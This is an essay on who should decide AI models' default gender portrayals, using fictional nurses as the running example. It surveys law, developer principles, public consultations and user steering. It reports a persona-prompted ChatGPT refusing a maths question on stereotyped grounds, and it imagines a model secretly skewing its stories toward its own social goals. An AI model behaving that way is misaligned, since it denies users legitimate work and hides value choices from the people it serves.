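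An election determines who within a country may decide, but not what they may decide. In 2021, Hungary's elected parliament voted 157 to 1 to restrict minors' access to depictions of homosexuality. An electoral mandate is still worth having, because a later majority can repeal a mistake. But repeal is a weaker safeguard if the law has shaped what voters read, and a government that controls the stories they read has an advantage in keeping its majority.

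Colorado and the EU mainly regulate what software does to applicants, borrowers and students. Existing law defines when rejecting an applicant is unlawful, and someone can check whether that happened. There is no similar agreed standard for stories. A rule that governments may regulate decisions but not the content of private stories would block both imagined laws. People on each side could therefore accept it without knowing who will win the next election.

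This distinction doesn't by itself settle whether equality or tradition should prevail. A state could require hiring software to prefer men for well-paid jobs, on the ground that men should support families. Only a right to equal treatment rules that out, so both distinctions are needed.

Some cases fall between decisions and stories. If a careers chatbot tells a boy that nursing would not suit him, its words may lead him to give up that career. Colorado's law would probably not cover that advice, because no school or employer has made a decision about him. Regulating the advice would be easier to defend than regulating stories, because the advice concerns a particular person and the state could require the chatbot to offer girls and boys the same range of jobs without deciding what proportion of nurses should be men.

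Schools are another exception. A state that runs schools has to choose what they teach, so it may set the defaults of a story generator it provides to pupils, as long as it does not indoctrinate them. A government that favours traditional gender roles will claim the same power, but if it has joined CEDAW without a relevant reservation, Article 10(c) requires it to work to eliminate stereotypes about those roles from education.

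A law about commercial chatbots' defaults is milder than a ban because users can still ask for any character they like. *Moody* is a serious obstacle to such laws in the United States. Elsewhere, a legislature could defend a rule against amplification in a model's unprompted stories if better evidence of harm appeared. An obligation to write half of all nurses as men would need a stronger justification, since it would impose the state's ideal on private writing. Requiring companies to publish their defaults is easier to justify than either. Supporters of equality and supporters of tradition would both learn how a model portrays nurses by default, and neither would have to trust the other's government to choose that default.

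## May developers, the public or users decide?

Publishing a model's default doesn't show that the company was entitled to choose it. Where no law settles how models portray nurses, the decision falls to developers, the public through some organised process, or each user.

### Five tests of authority

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what algorithmic power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company whose model portrays nurses admirably could still lack the authority to decide how everyone's stories portray them.

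Their work suggests five tests for anyone who wants to set a model's defaults:

- Consent: do the people who live with the choice accept it, or could they?
- Competence: does whoever chooses know enough to choose well?
- Accountability: can anyone make them explain the choice or pay for a bad one?
- Openness to revision: can people find mistakes and get them corrected?
- Protection of those affected: does the choice respect people who had no part in it, such as male nurses?

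### What developers have published

A small team can use very little material to change how a model describes women. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) showed this at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They picked eight sensitive topics, wrote a position on each drawing on US and international human rights law, and hired a professional writer to answer questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" Then they trained GPT-3 further on 80 question-and-answer pairs.

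To check how the extra training affected descriptions of women and men, Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" 800 times each. The original models' most common words for women included "Mom", a body part and a slur, while those for men included "Hero" and "King". After the extra training, "Independent" appeared for women and "Gentleman" for men. "Tomboy" also appeared, which they regarded as a new bias. Training on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia instead produced words such as "Petite" for women, so well-written training text alone didn't explain the change. The retrained model stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy on most tests of general ability.

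Human raters also preferred the retrained models, but they were told to judge how well each answer matched the positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written. The ratings show that the method works, but they don't show whether the positions were right. The two researchers themselves wrote that the power to define appropriate behaviour for everyone "cannot rest in any one entity", and warned that choosing positions for large groups could marginalise minorities.

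Developers now publish much longer accounts of how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude. They want Claude to weigh equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups along with creativity, autonomy and other values. On political and social topics, they want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and want it to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. They concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and aim for judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with.

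They recommend imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, because Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices". That is the right way to think about a story in which nobody specified the nurse's sex. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests, and Claude chooses that nurse's sex unprompted. They warn that a model that nudges millions of people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They suggest that one sign of manipulation is influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

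A hidden campaign to improve readers' attitudes would be hard to reconcile with these principles, and so would leaving a strong accidental stereotype in place without examining it. But the principles don't determine what share of the nurses in a model's output should be men.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also promises never to use ChatGPT's standing instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity. The February 2025 version of the Spec included a rule titled "Uphold fairness", which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was about treating people consistently regardless of demographics,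 which suits hiring better than fiction.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new text at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one passage, OpenAI objects to a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose". A model that made half its nurses men because it had concluded that society needed more male nurses would fit that description. The objection would not cover a ratio that OpenAI chose and announced, because the company would have made the decision publicly.

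The update also adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could support mirroring, because the belief that nursing is women's work is a social norm in many places. CEDAW's Article 5(a) obliges states to change such norms, so the default's effect depends heavily on who decides which norms are relevant.

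Rules about political balance cover only a small part of what models write. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. A request for a bedtime story about a nurse probably wouldn't count as any of these. If defaults influence people's ideas about gender, much of that influence will come from requests like this, which nobody thinks of as political.

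### How developers fare

Developers are better placed than the public or users to test a model's defaults and revise them. A company can generate 10,000 stories about nurses in an afternoon, count how many of the nurses are men, and test a change before releasing it. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to its Model Spec, and tries to keep the behaviour the Spec describes no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. But being good at training models doesn't mean developers understand nursing or what readers take from stories. Being able to revise a default within weeks also lets a company drop it just as quickly because a president or a large customer dislikes it.

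User consent is a weaker justification for letting developers decide. Users accept terms of service, but hardly any of them could know what those terms meant for how a model portrays nurses in fiction, and a child who hears one of its stories hasn't agreed to anything.

Publishing a model's principles helps hold its developer accountable. A commentary in Lawfare suggests that Anthropic's constitution invites more public review than the standing instructions other labs keep private. Journalists can compare a published principle with what the model writes, and customers can leave. The constitution, by Askell and colleagues, gives Claude a stricter standard for judging other people's power, which includes whether it faces "elections, courts, free press, institutional oversight". That standard was written with coups and election fraud in mind, but it is also fair to apply it to a company whose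 defaults reach hundreds of millions of readers. The public cannot vote out the people who approve those defaults, and male nurses who dislike how a model portrays them can do little more than submit feedback.

### Does harmlessness lean left?

If developers' principles favour one political side, the other side has a further reason to withhold consent. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that these principles favour the left and that this is nothing to regret.

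He starts from the common aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. Developers pursue harmlessness, he says, by preventing hate speech and exclusion and by counteracting historical prejudice, all of which progressives support. Honesty means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. The principles that developers train models on omit values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

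The evidence that models lean left is weaker than the number of studies makes it look. Hagendorff concedes that many of these studies use poor methods, such as giving a model a political questionnaire designed for people, and that results change with the topic and phrasing. He still concludes that the lean is real because so many papers agree. He may well be right, but papers that share a flawed method can all be wrong in the same way.

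A more basic objection to his premise about harm is that people on the right also want to prevent harm, but disagree with others about what is harmful. A traditionalist may think that stories in which mothers always have careers teach girls to look down on women who stay at home. Appealing to harmlessness can't settle that dispute, because someone must first decide which harms count.

Honesty doesn't always favour the left either. When Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, its error favoured an egalitarian view, and training for honesty should remove it. Hagendorff cites a 2024 experiment by Suyash Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained on truthfulness data leaned left. But the lean was strong on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. A commitment to scientific consensus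 can't explain that pattern by itself.

Hagendorff's argument relies partly on group averages, for example that left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking. Even if these averages are accurate, they don't show whether a particular conservative view is harmful. Judging a view by the average traits of the people who hold it resembles judging an individual by their group, which fairness training is meant to prevent.

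The claim about missing values is also somewhat out of date. Askell and colleagues include the rule of law and legitimate authority among the values Claude should weigh, and OpenAI has its new default on social norms. Neither is the same as respect for tradition, so some imbalance remains.

Hagendorff is right that alignment can't be neutral, and developers who admit this are more credible than those who deny it. His claim that a political lean is inevitable is too strong, since much of the lean depends on how developers define harm and which raters they hire. If it were true, developers would need other people's agreement more, because they could no longer present their choices as technical. They also couldn't use harmlessness to decide whether 13 or 50 of every 100 nurses in a model's writing should be men.

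### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans draft principles for a model. The sample for the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, was roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, but excluded people with no familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

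Polis sorts voters into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. To choose principles, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement across groups. If A is the number of people in a group who agree with a statement and N the number in that group who voted on it, each group contributes

(A + 1) / (N + 2)

and the score is the product of the groups' contributions. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300. A statement with the support of 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller has an overall majority of about 76%, but scores only 0.29. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher, despite having fewer supporters. One proposal that failed for lack of agreement between the groups was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

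About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept the training otherwise the same. The two models had similar political leanings and performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and users found them similarly helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer.

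A model that copies what Americans write or rate highly will pick up their stereotypes, but a model trained on rules that Americans proposed was less stereotyped. People may want a model to behave better than they do. One experiment with a small model can't establish this firmly, especially since the researchers removed some statements and reworded others before training.

In an August 2025 exercise it called collective alignment, OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than rules. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model responses to contested questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found that participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it drafted changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. For example, it rejected a proposal to allow political messages tailored to individuals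 because of the risk of mass manipulation.

That refusal was probably wise, but it shows that OpenAI was in charge. The company wrote the questions, its models wrote the answers, and its staff decided which objections to accept. Developers learned more about what people want from both exercises but kept all the authority. A thousand people can reflect public opinion quite accurately even though nobody has chosen them as representatives. The American sample also had no standing to speak for users elsewhere, and 1,000 people across 19 countries is only about 50 per country.

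### Can a majority authorise a stereotype?

Suppose a properly elected assembly voted, after months of hearings, that models should portray male nurses as men who failed to become doctors. The process would be accountable and open to revision, since voters could replace the assembly. Male nurses would still have grounds for complaint, because the majority agreed to something that happens to other people. Like Marta's father-in-law in the earlier example, the majority is expressing external preferences, and even if many people share them, they don't amount to the consent of the people they concern.

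The Polis score would not reliably protect male nurses, because it guards against one opinion group outvoting another and they are not an opinion group. They make up fewer than two in every 1,000 American adults, so a sample of about 1,000 might include one or none. If both opinion groups find the failed-doctor joke funny, the joke scores very well.

A majority can legitimately settle many other questions, such as whether fictional nurses should match the workforce's gender split or be half men and half women. Reasonable people disagree about this, and neither answer demeans anyone. The public may choose among defaults that treat people as equals, but no vote makes it acceptable to portray a group as inferior. Human rights law limits governments in roughly the same way. A public consultation can also help small groups by doing more than counting votes. For example, it can deliberately recruit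 male nurses, let them respond to proposals about their job, and require the organisers to answer objections in writing.

Women are not a minority, and they share many of the stereotypes about women. A vote on those stereotypes therefore has more authority than one in which men decide for women, but a woman hurt by a stereotype can still object to other women's choice.

### A community that votes on its advice

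Reddit's relationship advice forum is an example of a public with strong norms of its own. Members vote on comments, and the advice with the most votes tends to be blunt. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared the top comments on 11,565 posts with advice from four models, one each from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. He used word lists to measure features such as how much the advice talked about leaving a partner versus staying.

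The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the forum's members, but were much less likely to recommend leaving. On a scale where higher scores mean more talk of leaving, the top comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. The gap widened as agreement in the forum grew. Van Nuenen picked out 153 posts, many about controlling partners, on which at least 70% of the substantial comments favoured leaving. The top comments on those posts scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

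The models' caution doesn't seem to come from uncertainty about the facts. All four models independently put the problem in 891 posts in a category involving harm, yet their average score on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling.

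These models don't mirror this community, but it's harder to say whether they should. Van Nuenen treats the forum as a comparison, not an ideal, because the forum's advice assumes that people have money and somewhere to go, and its voting favours certainty. The voters also haven't met the husband and bear none of the consequences if she follows their advice, and leaving a violent partner without preparation can be dangerous. But many of them have read thousands of similar posts, and someone in a controlling relationship may have heard often enough that she should try to see his side.

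The study tested four low-cost models and used word lists, which are a crude way to measure advice. Still, it shows that a developer's default can differ from a community's judgement where the community is most confident, and that a user who sees only the default may never learn of the difference. Better advice would name the behaviour, tell her she is free to leave, and explain how to do so safely. Neither the forum nor the models did this consistently.

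### Three ways to serve users

If users decide, no one has to find one answer for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can accommodate people who disagree.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the views that a society considers acceptable to discuss. If a user asks whether hospitals should try to recruit more men as nurses, the model would set out the case for recruitment, the case for leaving people to choose, and the view that pay matters more than either. This works well for policy questions but is harder to apply to fiction, because one story can't portray a nurse in every reasonable way. A model could still offer two openings and let the user pick.

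A steerable model faithfully reflects whatever perspective or attribute the user specifies. A user can ask for equal numbers of male and female nurses, a realistic 1970 hospital ward, or stories that suit a traditional family, and get it.

Distributional pluralism, described in the case for mirroring, matches a model's outputs to a population, so about 13 of every 100 nurses would be men when the user doesn't specify a gender. Individual users would have no say. A person who always wants male nurses would get the same mixture as one who never does.

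Consent best justifies letting users steer a model when the user is the only reader. That user knows what the story is for, can change the request in seconds, and bears most of the consequences. The justification is weaker when other people bear them. A teacher who prints 30 stories for a class, or a publisher who builds a children's app on a model, makes choices for readers who can't adjust them. A recruiter's instruction to prefer women, or men, deserves no deference. Users also can't oversee the overall pattern in a model's outputs.

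### When steering stereotypes the user

A model that adapts to a group needs an accurate idea of what its members are like. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested whether models have one in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), using four models and 3,200 participants covering 16 demographic identities. They collected answers from members of a group, from outsiders imagining how a member would answer, and from models told to answer as a member. The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' than to the members', probably because people seldom state their identity when they write about ordinary things. Text that mentions blindness, for example, is disproportionately written by outsiders describing blind people. Using names associated with a group instead of labels reduced the problem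 but didn't remove it.

In *Bias Runs Deep* (2024), Shashank Gupta and colleagues gave an older version of ChatGPT various personas and tested its reasoning. Its accuracy fell with most of the personas. In one case, it declined to answer a question, claiming that as a Black person it couldn't do the mathematics.

Steering a model towards a community can also reproduce the community's tone but not its substance. Van Nuenen told the models to reply as a member of the forum would, using 500 posts. The gap between the models and the forum shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for advising people to leave. But it grew by 77% on his measure of whether advice gives people permission to act or only validates their feelings. DeepSeek produced a convincing "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept sympathising.

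The risk increases when a model adjusts to a user without being asked. OpenAI's October update includes guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want, and Mowshowitz reports that it also cautions against overgeneralising. Suppose a model remembers that a user attends church and, because of that, starts writing all the nurses in her stories as women. It would be stereotyping her as well as nurses. It is much safer to use the preferences she has stated about stories than to infer them from who she is.

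### The default that remains

Even a perfectly steerable model needs a default. Suppose 2% of the nurses a model generates are men, and 5 in 100 users change their settings to an even split. The share of men across all users rises only to 4.4%. The other 95 haven't endorsed 2%, and most have never thought about it.

A developer could ask every user to choose during set-up. That would improve consent, but the answers would depend on how the options were worded. Many people would pick "realistic" over "adjusted", and many would pick "balanced" over "stereotyped", though both pairs could describe the same two settings. Few people also want to answer questions about nurses, engineers, judges and every other occupation before their first conversation.

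More detailed instructions won't remove the gap either. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment to an incomplete contract, one that can't provide for every situation in advance. An instruction to avoid "harmful bias" is incomplete because what counts as harmful, or as bias, depends on context. In ordinary contracts, law and custom fill such gaps. Stanczak and colleagues want the people affected to help fill them for models, and see the lack of a full specification as an opportunity to involve them.

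For now the developer decides, since only it can measure a default across all its users and change it. This is a poor reason to let the company act alone. After each major update, it could publish the share of men and women its model writes in, say, 200 occupations, along with its target for each occupation and the reason for that target. It could submit disputed targets to a public panel that includes people who do those jobs, and commit to replying publicly whenever it rejects the panel's advice. A male nurse who disliked how the model portrayed him could then dispute a specific figure, and someone would have to answer him.
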